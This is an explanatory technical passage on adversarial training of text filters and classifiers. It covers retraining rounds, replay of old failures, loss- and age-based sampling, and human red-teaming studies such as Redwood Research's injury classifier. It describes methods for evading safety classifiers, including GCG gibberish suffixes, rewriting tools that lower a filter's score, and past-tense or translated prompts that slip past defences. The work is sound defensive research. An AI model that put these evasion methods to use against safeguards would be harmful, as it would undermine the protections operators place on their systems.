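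The attacker in these experiments knew both classifiers and the probability of each being used. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under a 100-step attack rose from 42% for standard adversarial training to 55% for the pair, while clean accuracy fell from 83% to 80%. On CIFAR-100, accuracy under attack rose from 26% to 40%. Attacks on the first classifier work less well on the second, so it is hard to find one change that fools both. Pinot and colleagues did not prove any minimum accuracy for the trained pair, and they warned that better attacks keep appearing.

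Choosing between the classifiers at random is a poor fit for a public forum, because an attacker can repost the same text until the weaker one is chosen. The operator could stop this by blocking any text that either classifier flags, but harmless posts would then have to pass both. A second classifier trained only on failures might reject many of them.

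## When to retrain and which old failures to keep

Weights and mixing rates apply to a single training run, but the search for failures continues after it ends. Developers therefore have to decide how many new failures to collect before retraining, whether to continue from the current model or start from scratch, and how many old failures to include each time.

### A few large rounds or many small ones

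Suppose the makers can collect 1,600 failures. They could gather them all against one model and retrain once, or gather 200 at a time and retrain eight times. In one large round, everyone attacks the same model, so a single easy weakness can fill much of the pool, like the digit trick with its 500 entries. In small rounds, retraining on the first 200 failures may teach the model to handle digits, and the searchers then have to find other weaknesses. This should give a more varied pool, though each later failure will probably take longer to find.

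Small rounds also take more work, because after each one the makers must choose a new threshold and check that the filter still treats ordinary posts properly. And 200 failures may be too few to teach the model what the variants of a trick have in common. But some operators respond to a new jailbreak (a prompt that gets past a model's safety measures) within days, and they can't wait for a thousand examples. Dinan and colleagues stopped after three rounds, while one study with human attackers ran for 20.

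### Continuing from the current model or starting again

Dinan and colleagues trained a new model on all their data in every round. For the filter with 160,000 ordinary examples and 1,600 failures, three passes through the data would process about 485,000 examples. Continuing to train the current model on 1,000 selected examples would take about 1/485 of the computation.

A model that continues training on new examples can forget how to handle earlier ones. The training loss covers only the current training set, so training will make a parameter change that helps with a new trick even if it makes the model fail on an old one. The usual remedy is replay, which means mixing some old examples into the new training set.

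Retraining from scratch avoids this problem, because the model trains on all the examples throughout. It also makes mistakes easier to undo. If a reviewer finds that a batch of failures was mislabelled, the developers can remove its influence by leaving it out of the next run. A model that continues from the old parameters may keep some of what it learnt from that batch.

### Forgetting weaker attacks

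A classifier can severely forget old attacks even when the new ones are stronger versions of them. In *Curriculum Adversarial Training*, Cai, Du and colleagues (2018) trained image classifiers in a series of lessons. The first lesson used unaltered images, the second used one step of projected gradient descent, and each later lesson added a step, up to seven for CIFAR-10 and ten for SVHN (photographs of house numbers). When accuracy against all the attacks used so far had not improved for ten epochs, they restored the best parameters and started the next lesson.

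On house numbers, a network that had finished the seven-step lesson resisted six-step attacks almost 100% of the time, but its accuracy under those attacks fell below 10% during the nine-step lesson. This may have happened because Cai and colleagues made each step smaller when they used more of them, so the two attacks altered images differently, and the network may have learnt the peculiarities of the latest ones.

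Their remedy, batch mixing, gives every attack strength used so far an equal share of each batch. The nine-step lesson has ten strengths, counting unaltered images, so a batch of 200 has 20 images of each. For the accuracy figures in the table, an image counts as correct only if no attack at any strength used in training can fool the network.

| Training | CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | CIFAR-10, DenseNet-161 | House numbers, ResNet-50 | House numbers, DenseNet-161 |
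|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest attack throughout | 45.8% | 46.7% | 19.6% | 56.0% |
| Lessons without mixing | 67.5% | 63.9% | 10.7% | 8.3% |
| Lessons with mixed batches | 73.4% | 73.1% | 79.0% | 65.2% |

Mixing added 6 to 9 points on CIFAR-10 and 57 to 68 points on house numbers, where forgetting had been much worse.

Replay gave almost no protection against stronger attacks, however. When Cai and colleagues added attacks of up to 100 steps and some other methods to the test, all four networks trained with lessons and mixed batches scored below 3%. On CIFAR-10, the networks trained with lessons but no mixing still scored about 41%. Replay had preserved the defence against familiar attacks, but the networks trained with it fitted those attacks so closely that they did worse against unfamiliar ones. Networks trained on attacks of mixed strengths from the beginning, without lessons, scored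 29% to 39%.

The full method also rounds each pixel to one of 16 brightness levels before classifying the image, which leaves the attacker fewer possible changes. With rounding, the four networks scored between 66% and 76%. Other researchers had already defeated rounding when it was the only defence, so these scores may be too high if the test attacks did not account for it.

For a text filter, replay with equal shares has a practical limit. Each round's failures would get a tenth of the space for failures after 10 rounds, and a hundredth after 100. The newest failures would get the same small share, even though the model has yet to learn them.

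### Choosing attacks by loss and age

Howe, Zajac and colleagues (2024) studied how well language models of different sizes learn from attacks in *Exploring Scaling Trends in LLM Robustness*. They turned Pythia models of 14 million to 12 billion parameters into classifiers for tasks such as recognising spam and judging film reviews. Their main attack, GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), adds ten tokens, or pieces of words, to the end of a text. At each step it uses the model's gradient to suggest replacements for single tokens, tries 128 of them and keeps the best. The added text usually looks like gibberish.

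They began with 2,000 clean examples and added 200 successful attacks per round, so after 30 rounds about three quarters of the training data were attacks. In a revised procedure from 2025, Howe and colleagues kept the size of the training set constant. Each round has three parts:

1. Attack some of the 20,000 clean training texts and add 200 attacked texts to the pool.
2. Build a training set of 1,000 texts with up to 800 from the pool, and fill the rest with randomly chosen clean texts.
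3. Continue training the current model on this set.

The pool apparently includes attacks that failed to fool the model, so not every text in it is a mined failure. The attacks also become stronger from round to round. In round r of R, the number of GCG steps is

8 + (r / R) × (64 − 8).

A one-billion-parameter model trains for eight rounds, which gives this schedule.

| Round | Attacked texts in the pool | Attacked texts in training | Clean texts in training | GCG steps |
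|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 200 | 800 | 15 |
| 2 | 400 | 400 | 600 | 22 |
| 3 | 600 | 600 | 400 | 29 |
| 4 | 800 | 800 | 200 | 36 |
| 8 | 1,600 | 800 | 200 | 64 |

The share of attacked texts thus rises from 20% to 80% in four rounds and stays there. Howe and colleagues also made the attack stronger over time because an attack of fixed strength rarely succeeded in the later rounds. Cai and colleagues waited for progress to stall before moving on, but this schedule moves on whether or not the model has learnt the current attack.

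From the fifth round, the pool holds more than 800 texts and the program has to choose among them. It ranks them by loss and by age, with the highest numbers for the highest loss and the newest texts, and averages the two ranks. It then samples in proportion to

exp(0.005 × average rank).

A text's chance therefore halves for every 140 places or so that its average rank drops, since ln 2 / 0.005 ≈ 139.

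### The sampling rule in round 10

Smaller models train for more than eight rounds. By round 10 their pool holds 2,000 texts, and the program draws 800 of them. The three attacks below have different histories, and their losses are assumed to come from the current model.

| Attack | Age rank | Loss rank | Average | Relative chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New, medium loss | 1,900 | 1,000 | 1,450 | 850 |
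| From round 1, forgotten | 100 | 2,000 | 1,050 | 115 |
| From round 1, still learnt | 100 | 100 | 100 | 1 |

When the model forgets an old attack, the attack's loss rises and its chance of selection can increase about a hundredfold, so the rule replays old attacks mostly when the model has forgotten them. But a new attack is still seven times as likely to be selected as the forgotten one, even though the model handles the new attack better. At the same loss rank, each round of age lowers a text's chance of selection by 39%.

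The newest round's share of the draws depends on how loss and age are related. If they are unrelated, the round's 200 attacks take about 40%. The share is probably higher, because the model has already trained on the old attacks and will usually have lower losses on them. If the loss and age rankings agree completely, the share reaches 63%.

| Attacks from | Uniform sampling | Loss unrelated to age | Loss and age ranks identical |
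|---|---|---|---|
| Round 10 | 10% | 40% | 63% |
| Round 9 | 10% | 24% | 23% |
| Round 5 | 10% | 3% | 0.4% |
| Round 1 | 10% | 0.4% | 0.01% |

These figures assume that the program can draw the same text more than once, which Howe and colleagues don't specify. If it can't, the newest round can supply at most 200 of the 800 texts, or 25%, and the 800 will include many more old attacks.

Using ranks limits the influence of extreme losses. An attack with the highest loss in the pool gets the same weight whether that loss is 5 or 20. Ranking would also limit the damage from wrong labels, although a mislabelled text would keep a high rank for as long as the model disagreed with its label. Howe and colleagues had little reason to worry about wrong labels, since adding ten meaningless tokens to an email rarely changes whether it is spam.

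They report no comparison of their sampling rule with uniform sampling, or with ranking by loss or age alone. Their results show that the whole procedure works on their tasks, but not how much the sampling rule contributes. A fair comparison would need several training runs for each rule. Before any adversarial training, models that differed only in random seed or amount of pretraining varied in robustness about as much as models that differed tenfold in size.

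### What the models learnt from the attacks

In the 2024 experiments, a 30-step GCG attack succeeded against undefended models nearly 100% of the time. Models trained against a 10-step version resisted the 30-step attack much better, and larger models improved more. In the revised experiments, the protection from training against attacks of up to 64 steps also carried over to 128-step attacks at every model size.

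Accuracy on clean texts stayed the same or improved during training on GCG attacks, even though only a fifth of the training examples were clean from the fourth round on. The 80% share of attacked texts was probably harmless because each one was an ordinary text with ten tokens added, so the attacks had the same topics and labels as the clean data. Messages written to fool a filter don't have the same topics and labels as clean data, so this result doesn't justify using an 80% share of them.

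Training on a different attack gave less consistent results. In the 2024 version, Howe and colleagues trained models on random tokens, chosen without the gradient, and tested them on GCG. For models with over 100 million parameters, GCG's success rate fell below 25% within four rounds. Against even the best of the smaller models, GCG still succeeded about 70% of the time after ten rounds. In the revised experiments, however, smaller models benefited more than larger ones. Howe and colleagues suspect that the small models detect attacks with simple rules, so seeing many strange endings is enough to help them. The number of rounds may also matter, because the smallest models now trained on random tokens for 250 rounds and the largest for five.

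The position of the added tokens also made a large difference. Models trained on tokens at the end of a text also resisted tokens inserted 90% of the way through, but not tokens at the beginning. They may have learnt to ignore strange material only near the end. One exception was a Qwen2.5 model with half a billion parameters, which gained protection at the 90% position on spam, but not on the harder task of judging which of two conversations was less harmful.

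*Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, by Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, describes a similar weakness in adversarially trained language models. Putting a request in the past tense or translating it into another language can still get past their defences. Hu and colleagues argue that current methods lower the loss on the training attacks but cover too little of the range of possible prompts. More rounds of the same attack would not fix this, so filter developers would do better to change the attack method between rounds and keep examples of each method for replay.

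### The cost of another round

When attacks are automatic, retraining can take a very small share of the total compute. Attacking 200 texts with 64 steps and 128 candidates per step takes about 1.6 million forward passes through the model. Training on 1,000 examples takes about as much compute as 3,000 forward passes, because each example needs a forward pass and a backward pass, which takes twice as much compute. Splitting the same search into twice as many rounds would add almost nothing to the total.

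Extra rounds can also make up for a smaller model. Howe and colleagues found that a model with 17.6 million parameters was more robust after eight rounds than one with 44.7 million after four, and its training took slightly less compute. But each additional round helps less than the one before, and larger models seemed to end up more robust if training went on long enough.

When people search for failures, each one costs much more to find, and developers can't get a stronger attack on demand. They can still strengthen the search gradually, for example by hiring more skilled attackers, giving them more time or showing them the model's scores.

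### When it is safe to drop learnt examples

Felzenszwalb and colleagues, whose proof for support vector machines came up in the history of hard negative mining, used a cache of hard examples because their full dataset was too large to train on at once. Their method repeats these steps:

1. Train the classifier on the cache until it reaches the best solution for those examples.
2. Stop if the cache contains every hard example in the full dataset.
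3. Otherwise, drop easy examples from the cache and add hard ones from the dataset.

"Easy" and "hard" have exact meanings here. Let s be the classifier's score for an example, counted as positive when it favours the correct label. A support vector machine uses the loss

max(0, 1 − s).

An example with s above 1 is easy and has zero loss. Its loss stays at zero after a small change to the classifier, such as one that lowers s from 2.3 to 2.2, so dropping the example doesn't change the solution. The total loss is also convex, so any local minimum is a global minimum. Once the cache contains every hard example, the best solution for the cache is therefore also the best solution for the whole dataset.

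A neural network trained with cross-entropy doesn't meet these conditions. Its loss on a learnt example is small but never zero, so ten thousand examples with a loss of 0.01 contribute 100 to the total, about as much as 33 failures with a loss of 3.0. If the makers drop all ten thousand, the loss no longer penalises wrong answers on them, and the model can start to forget them. The loss of a neural network isn't convex either, so the result can depend on the order of the training examples.

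The makers of a text filter can't apply the stopping rule either, because attackers can always write another message, whereas Felzenszwalb and colleagues could search their whole fixed set of images for hard examples. But the makers can still copy the practice of rechecking dropped examples. Testing a new model on 1,600 stored failures takes very little computation, and any it gets wrong again can go back into the training set.

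### Training on everything found so far

DAgger (dataset aggregation) keeps all its old training examples. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) introduced it for programs that learn a task by copying an expert, such as steering a car in a racing game. If such a program trains only on the expert's driving, its first mistake can take it to a part of the road where the expert never went, and it is then more likely to make another. With an error rate of ε in situations the expert encountered, the expected number of mistakes over T steps can grow with T²ε rather than Tε. For ε = 0.1% and T = 100, T²ε is 10 and Tε is 0.1.

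DAgger runs the current program, asks the expert for the right action in every situation the program reached, and trains a new version on those answers and all the earlier data. After several rounds, it returns the version that did best in validation. Ross and colleagues report that it outperformed earlier methods at the racing game and at Super Mario Bros.

A filter judges each text separately, so its errors don't compound in this way. But it has the same underlying problem, because changing the model changes its future inputs. Attackers respond to a new filter with new tricks, much as a new driving program ends up in new places.

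The guarantee for DAgger rests on regret. If θᵢ is the model in round i and ℓᵢ is the loss on the data collected with that model, the average regret after N rounds is

(1/N) · Σ ℓᵢ(θᵢ) − min over θ of (1/N) · Σ ℓᵢ(θ).

For a filter, the first term would be the versions' average loss, with each version measured on the attacks aimed at it. The second is the average loss of the best single model, chosen after seeing all the attacks. If the versions average 0.9 and the best single model averages 0.4, the regret is 0.5. Ross and colleagues show that training on all the data so far drives the regret towards zero if the loss is bounded and strongly convex (curved upwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount). The versions' average loss then approaches 0.4, and at least one version must do no worse than that average.

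This holds even if an adversary chooses the losses, as can happen with filters, but it requires strong convexity, and the loss of a neural network is not strongly convex in its parameters. The guarantee is also only relative to the best single model, so if no model of that size can handle all the attacks, every version may do badly. And it covers only the attacks in each round, not those from more capable attackers who arrive after the filter goes into use. Dunn and colleagues' classifier, for example, was trained on every round's images, but the retuned generator kept producing images that it misclassified.

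The theory also doesn't require keeping every old example. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) points out that any learning method with vanishing regret has a similar guarantee, including some that update the model only on each new batch. Gradient descent qualifies when the loss is convex. In the standard analysis, its steps shrink over time, so the latest batch can't undo everything the model learned from earlier ones. Developers who train a filter on each new batch without shrinking the steps lose that protection and have to rely on replaying old examples.

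There is also an argument for giving the earliest data less weight. Ross and colleagues note that the first few programs may make many mistakes in situations that a better program would never reach. They let the expert do some of the driving in the early rounds so that the data contain fewer of these situations, although the version without this help often worked best. Early failures of a filter are different, because an attacker can return to an old trick at any time. A first-round failure may add little to training once the model has learnt it, but it is still worth keeping as a test.

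An earlier version of a classifier may be better than the latest. DAgger's guarantee applies to the best version in the series, and Cai and colleagues went back to earlier parameters at the end of every lesson. To make a similar choice, a filter's makers would have to save each version and compare them all on the same recent attacks, old failures and ordinary posts, all kept out of every version's training data.

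## Experiments with failures written by people

People can invent new tricks and rewrite whole sentences, but each attack takes minutes of paid work, and so does each attempt to fool the retrained classifier. Ziegler and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety group, paid for both in their work on the injury filter. Redwood Research later published a critical reassessment of the project that is relevant to how to weight failures.

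### Three ways to attack the injury filter

Each example was a snippet, made of three sentences from a story and a fourth for the classifier to judge. An injury was anything at least as bad as a cut or a bruise, including illness and death. Only 2.4% of random snippets were injurious, so the team searched for likely ones, for example by looking for "sliced" near the name of a weapon and away from any food. This brought the injurious share of the initial training data to 10%. The team then collected attacks in three ways:

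1. **By hand.** Contractors wrote snippets on a web page that showed the classifier's score. They could submit a snippet if it scored below 5% and they believed that someone got hurt in it.
2. **By paraphrase.** GPT-3, a language model, rewrote the hand-written attacks with new names and details. The team discarded every version that the classifier flagged and continued until it had 5 to 10 unflagged versions of each attack.
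3. **With a rewriting tool.** Contractors edited injurious snippets until the score fell below 5%. The tool highlighted the words with the most influence on the score and offered replacements for any word, sorted by how much they would lower it.

After each kind of attack, the team trained a new classifier on all the data collected so far. The team relied on people because no program could reliably tell whether an altered sentence still described an injury. They also tried to train a language model to write snippets on which two classifiers disagreed, but the disagreements often came from false alarms rather than missed injuries, and the snippets lacked variety.

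### How many of the attacks were real failures

Every training set had 166,210 snippets, because each attack replaced an ordinary one. The final set had 18,910 attacks, or 11.4%.

| Source | Snippets in the final set | Share with an injury | Snippets with an injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fan fiction | 147,300 | 10% | 14,700 |
| Written by hand | 1,492 | 46% | 690 |
| Paraphrases | 12,514 | 21% | 2,600 |
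| Tool-assisted rewrites | 4,904 | 62% | 3,000 |

Only about a third of the attacks were mined failures. The labellers found no injury in most of the others, so the classifier had correctly given them low scores. The share of mined failures was lowest among paraphrases, probably because many of the originals were harmless and GPT-3 sometimes removed the injury when rewriting. Discarding every paraphrase that the classifier flagged also removed some with real injuries and kept harmless ones.

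The confirmed failures came to about 6,400 snippets, or 3.8% of the data. The team repeated injurious snippets, from both attacks and ordinary fan fiction, three to five times to bring the two classes closer in size. With these repeats, mined failures made up roughly 9% to 13% of the training examples. In a preliminary experiment, repeating the injurious snippets seemed to improve performance, but the effect was not statistically significant.

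The harmless attacks may have helped keep false positives down. The first classifier rejected 25.5% of harmless test snippets and the final one 24.5%. In the chat-filter project, by contrast, every attack in the pool was offensive, and precision fell.

### Attackers needed twice as long

Contractors tested the classifiers by attacking them with the rewriting tool for 14 days. Each day, the team assigned every contractor to a randomly chosen classifier without saying which one. Two other people checked each attack, and a third settled disagreements. The contractors needed more time per successful attack against each successive classifier.

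A smaller experiment compared attacks with and without the tool. The table gives the average time to find a failure, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| | First classifier | Final classifier |
|---|---|---|
| With the tool | 13 minutes (12–14) | 26 minutes (24–29) |
| Without the tool | 20 minutes (16–24) | 44 minutes (31–67) |

The final classifier was therefore about twice as hard to fool either way. The attacks that beat it worked nearly as well on the earlier classifiers, so most of its weaknesses were old ones that retraining had not removed.

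The remaining failures also seemed milder. One researcher, who didn't know which classifier each snippet had fooled, rated ten snippets per classifier for how severe and how obvious the injury was. The worst snippet that fooled the first classifier made clear that a character had lost a hand, while the worst for the final classifier only implied that someone's father had died. Forty snippets and one rater are weak evidence, but the trend is consistent with the longer search times.

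On ordinary snippets, retraining made no measurable difference. The first classifier missed only 2 of the 2,447 injurious snippets in the test set, which left almost no room for improvement, and comparing error rates this low takes a far larger sample. Ziegler and colleagues estimated that the rate of injuries getting through the whole system fell from 3.0 to 2.2 per 100,000 sentences, but the confidence intervals (0 to 7.0 and 0 to 5.6) overlapped almost completely. Replacing 11.4% of the ordinary data with attacks caused no visible loss of accuracy.

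### What the reassessment found

Redwood Research later added a note to its first announcement of these results, calling the announcement's tone "overly positive". Ziegler told Filan, in *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, that the results were "a little bit disappointing". The team had hoped that adversarial training would make failures on ordinary text much rarer still.

The most important new finding was that the classifier had learnt surprisingly little from the attacks. Redwood Research ran it on 1,513 held-out tool-assisted rewrites and counted a snippet as injurious if it scored above 50%. The classifier classified more than 99% of them as harmless. About two thirds of the rewrites were injurious according to the original paper, so it detected at most 15 of roughly 1,000 injuries.

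This appears to contradict Ziegler and colleagues, who reported very low false negative rates on held-out attacks of the kinds each classifier had trained on. The threshold explains the difference. They set the final classifier's threshold at 0.18%, so a snippet whose score rose from 0.1% to 1% would count as caught, even though its loss would fall only from 6.9 to 4.6 and a threshold of 50% would still class it as harmless. Training had raised the scores of these attacks enough to block them, but the classifier still gave them a very low probability of containing an injury.

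Redwood Research reports that 79% of the training rewrites were injurious, while Ziegler and colleagues report 62%. The difference may come from how snippets that labellers marked "Unsure" were treated, since the team counted them as injurious in training. The finding holds with either figure, because most of the rewrites were injurious and the classifier called nearly all of them harmless.

Obvious failures also remained. A researcher using the tool took about 40 minutes to write a sentence in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly, followed by irrelevant words about patrol vehicles and night-time spying. The classifier gave it a 0.10% chance of being injurious. Most of the contractors' attacks had been borderline, so the training data contained few failures this blatant.

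Redwood Research also thought it had updated the model too rarely. It did so only once while contractors were using the rewriting tool, so they could keep reusing the same simple tactics. Redwood suspected that part of the measured improvement came from the classifier learning features specific to those attacks.

Ziegler told Filan that the definition of injury had been too broad. He would have preferred a narrow definition of the failures that matter and a wider one for training, to leave a margin of safety. For a threat filter, that would mean training on veiled and ambiguous threats as well as clear ones, but judging the filter mainly by how many clear threats it misses.

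### Why repeating the attacks may have changed nothing

Ziegler and colleagues informally tested repeating the human-written attacks more often and found almost no effect. They don't say at which stage they tried this, and the mixing rate depends heavily on the stage. If they repeated the attacks five times on top of the fivefold repetition of injurious snippets, mined failures would have made up about 7% of the training data in the first round but about 30% by the last.

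The reassessment suggests some reasons why the extra weight might not have helped. Redwood Research thought its models were too small to learn much from about 6,000 attacks, and repeating an example doesn't help a model that isn't capable enough to learn from it. The attacks were also ambiguous, with labellers disagreeing about 10.2% of those in the final test, compared with 0.4% of ordinary snippets. Repeating an ambiguous snippet doesn't help the model learn where the boundary lies.

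The choice of threshold could also have hidden an effect. Ziegler and colleagues set each classifier's threshold as low as they could without making the filtered stories noticeably worse. If repeating the attacks raised the scores of all snippets, they would have chosen a higher threshold, which would have cancelled the change. If they judged the result on ordinary snippets, a classifier that missed only two had almost no room to improve.

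Fading of the effect of example weights, which happens in large networks, is an unlikely explanation because it takes many passes through the data and this classifier made only one. In theory, extra weight should also matter when a model fits some examples badly. The result is therefore some evidence that repetition alone couldn't fix this classifier, but only weak evidence against weighting in general, since a larger model trained on clearer failures might respond very differently.

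### Attacks compared with ordinary offensive messages

Ziegler and colleagues compared classifiers trained with and without attacks, but the same budget could instead go to collecting more ordinary examples. Dinan and colleagues compared these two options for their chat filter. They collected one set of offensive messages through three rounds of attacks and had crowdworkers write a second set with no model to fool. Each set had 3,000 offensive messages, 2,400 of which went into training.

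The table gives each model's F1 score for offensive messages, out of 100. F1 combines precision with the share of offensive messages caught.

| Test messages | First model | With ordinary offensive messages | With attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia comments | 83.3 | 82.1 | 78.0 |
| Ordinary offensive messages | 68.1 | 88.0 | 83.7 |
| Attacks from round 1 | 0 | 68.6 | 78.2 |
| Attacks from round 2 | 0 | 31.8 | 62.1 |
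| Attacks from round 3 | 0 | 13.7 | 59.9 |

The first model scored zero on all the attacks because workers could submit only messages that it had marked as safe. Training on ordinary offensive messages helped a lot against the first round's attacks but little against the third's. By then workers were using subtler insults, which people rarely write when no filter blocks them. On the other two tests, the model trained on attacks did 4 points worse.

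Tuning probably widened these gaps, because Dinan and colleagues adjusted each model's final cut-off and the weight of the new messages relative to the Wikipedia comments to suit held-out messages of the kind that model had trained on.

An older version of the filter also caught some attacks that a newer one missed. The model trained on the first round alone had an F1 score of 32.1 on the third round's attacks, all of which had fooled the model trained on two rounds. This suggests that retraining had partly moved the gaps instead of closing them, though it doesn't show that the second round of training did harm, because workers had searched for gaps only in the newer model. In the injury project, by contrast, most attacks on the final classifier also fooled its predecessors.

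### Question writers assigned at random

In a larger comparison, *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned people to write either attacks or ordinary examples. Each writer saw the first 100 words of a Wikipedia article, wrote five questions about it, and marked the answers in the text. One group tried to fool a BERT model and another tried to fool an ELECTRA model. Writers in both groups earned a $0.15 bonus for each question the model got wrong. A third group had no model to fool. The study took seven months, cost about $50,000, and produced over 150,000 questions.

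To separate the effect of trying to fool a model from the effect of succeeding, the researchers built three training sets of about 11,300 questions. The first contained only questions that had fooled BERT, the second was a random sample of all the questions from the group attacking BERT, and the third was a sample of ordinary questions from the group with no model. All three sets had the same number of questions for each article.

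They then added each set to 23,100 original training questions and trained several models, including RoBERTa. The new questions made up a third of the enlarged training data. The table gives the percentage of questions that RoBERTa answered exactly right. The first two tests contain attacks that an earlier project had collected against RoBERTa and BERT, and the others are existing collections of questions.

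| Training data | Attacks on RoBERTa | Attacks on BERT | SQuAD | NewsQA | TriviaQA | DROP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original questions only | 15.7 | 26.5 | 61.9 | 38.6 | 47.5 | 37.2 |
| Plus questions that fooled BERT | 25.2 | 35.9 | 58.2 | 33.9 | 38.8 | 43.3 |
| Plus a random sample from the same writers | 24.6 | 35.7 | 65.3 | 41.6 | 46.7 | 46.5 |
| Plus ordinary questions | 16.1 | 26.6 | 66.6 | 44.2 | 48.0 | 40.2 |

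Adding the failures raised accuracy on attacks by more than 9 points, while adding ordinary questions left it almost unchanged. But the failures lowered RoBERTa's accuracy on 10 of the 12 existing collections, compared with 6 for the random sample from the same writers and 4 for the ordinary questions. BERT started out much weaker, and the failures raised its accuracy on 10 of the 12. Both models still scored higher with ordinary questions than with failures on 11 of the 12, although some of the differences were small.

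A test on held-out original questions would have missed most of this harm. RoBERTa's accuracy on those questions was 73.5% without the failures in its training data and 72.6% with them. Similarly, a filter could get worse on text from another forum while its makers saw steady results on their own ordinary data.

Some of the harm may have come from the choice of topics. In held-out sets of 1,130 questions each, 148 of the ordinary questions began with "when", compared with 103 in the random sample from the writers attacking BERT and 50 of those that fooled it. Kaushik and colleagues suggest that BERT may have been better at questions about dates and people, which could have led writers to ask fewer of them. In a small sample, questions from both groups of attackers also required numerical reasoning more often than ordinary questions did. This fits the result on DROP, the only collection where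 training on failures worked better than training on ordinary questions for both models. DROP tests numerical reasoning, and its creators had also accepted only questions that fooled a model.

Wrong answers marked by the writers may explain part of the gap between the successful questions and the random sample. If a writer marked the wrong answer and the model gave the right one, the question counted as a success and earned the bonus. Kaushik and colleagues had other people check only about a fifth of the questions, and discarded a writer's work if at least 20% of the checked questions were wrong. Nie and colleagues had found confirmed failures more useful than other examples, but other people had confirmed the label of each one.

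### Twenty rounds of attacks

One round against a fixed model may not show what attacks can do. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) ran 20 rounds, each lasting about a day. Crowdworkers wrote statements about ten passages from old books, and the classifier judged whether each statement followed from its passage. One group attacked a model that the team retrained after every round on everything collected so far. Another attacked the original model throughout, and a third wrote statements with no model to fool.

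Each group wrote 550 statements per round. At least three other people labelled every statement, and the team kept only those where all three agreed, or four out of five did. This left about 7,000 statements per group. The team then trained RoBERTa on each group's statements and tested it on nearly 1,000 statements that researchers had written about the same passages without trying to fool a model.

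Training on ordinary statements gave the highest accuracy for the first four rounds, by which point each group had supplied roughly 1,400 usable statements. Accuracy with ordinary statements then levelled off, while accuracy with attacks continued to rise. After 20 rounds, the model trained on attacks against the updated classifier made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on ordinary statements. The model trained on attacks against the fixed classifier scored between these two, and all three differences were statistically significant. The best of the three models reached 84.4% accuracy, compared with 93.2% for people.

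Retraining also changed what people wrote. Statements aimed at the updated model used a wider vocabulary and resembled each other less than ordinary statements did. Those aimed at the fixed model resembled each other slightly more than ordinary statements did, as one would expect if writers had found a trick that kept working. This supports Redwood Research's view that it should have updated its model more often.

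Attacks cost about twice as much per example because people took longer to write and check them. Wallace and colleagues still considered them better value, because accuracy with ordinary statements had almost stopped rising. The same money would have bought about 40 rounds of ordinary data, which they did not collect. The advantage was smaller for ALBERT, a stronger language model. Trained on the same statements, it reached 83.1% accuracy with ordinary data and 85.8% with attacks on the updated model, or 16% fewer errors.

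These results conflict only partly with Kaushik and colleagues'. Wallace and colleagues' main test used the same ten passages as the training data. When they tested the models on two outside datasets, all three kinds of training performed about equally well, and none was clearly more accurate than the original model. Attacks therefore helped most on material like that in the training data, and neither team found a general benefit elsewhere. Kaushik and colleagues found losses where Wallace and colleagues found no change, perhaps because the training questions that had fooled BERT covered a narrower range of topics.

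Wallace and colleagues also kept every correctly labelled statement, whether or not it fooled the model. In Kaushik and colleagues' experiment, too, a mixture of successful and unsuccessful attacks usually trained a better model than successful attacks alone. This is a reason to also save and train on the attempts a text filter handled correctly, including harmless texts that an attacker wrongly thought were harmful.

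## Overfitting to the failures that were found

A retrained filter can handle nearly every failure in its pool and still be about as easy to fool as before. Suppose attackers got death threats past a filter by replacing letters with digits, and its makers retrained it on those threats. Four things can go wrong:

1. The filter memorises the threats and misses the next one because the attacker changed a name.
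2. The filter learns some other mark that the attacks share. If the attackers always put the digits in the last sentence, digits anywhere else still work.
3. The filter blocks harmless posts that contain usernames or licence plates.
4. The filter copes well with digits, so the attackers write the threat as a song lyric instead.

The sample weight, the mixing rate and the number of passes through the data affect each of these differently.

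### Memorising single texts

How often a model trains on a text depends on the text's weight and the number of passes. The mixing rate matters less directly, because a small pool must be repeated far more often than a large one to make up the same share of the training data.

When a classifier memorises the failures in its training data, its loss on them keeps falling, while its loss on held-out failures of the same kind levels off or rises.

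A similar gap appears even in standard adversarial training, which generates new attacks at every step. In *Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found that accuracy on attacked test images peaked partway through training and then declined, while accuracy on attacked training images kept rising. They called this robust overfitting and found it on four standard image datasets, including CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The result was surprising because ordinary image classifiers can usually train long after they fit their training data without losing much test accuracy.

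Their remedy was early stopping, which here means keeping the version of the network that best resisted attacks on held-out images. This matched the gains of almost all the more elaborate training methods published in the preceding years. Other common ways to limit overfitting did no better on their own.

A filter is probably more likely to memorise failures from a stored pool, because it trains on the same texts in every pass. To use early stopping, its makers would need to hold out some failures and watch the loss on those, because accuracy on ordinary posts could stay level while the filter memorised the whole pool. But early stopping can't detect that the filter relies on a mark the training failures share if the held-out failures have it too.

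### Learning the marks of one attack

Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, attacked programs that answer questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. They ended each paragraph with an added sentence that resembled the question but did not answer it. For the question "What city did Tesla move to in 1880?", the added sentence could be about Tadakatsu moving to Chicago in 1881. Across 16 published models, the average F1 score, which measures the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one, fell from 75.4 to 36.4.

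They then made an altered copy of each training example and retrained one of the models, BiDAF, on the originals and the copies. Its score under the attack rose from 34.8 to 70.4, and its score on ordinary paragraphs fell by only 0.7 points. The test paragraphs were new, so the model had not simply memorised its training examples.

Next, Jia and Liang moved the added sentence to the start of the paragraph and changed the fake answers, for example from "Jeff Dean" to "Charles Babbage". The retrained model scored 39.2 on this version, compared with 34.3 for the model without retraining. They concluded that the retrained model had probably learned to ignore the last sentence and reject the usual fake answers.

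Wang and Bansal (2018), in *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training*, tested this explanation on a stronger model. They compared two sets of altered paragraphs, each making up 20% of the training data. One set was made with the original attack. In the other, the distracting sentence was placed at a random position and the fake answer came from a large pool. The table gives F1 scores.

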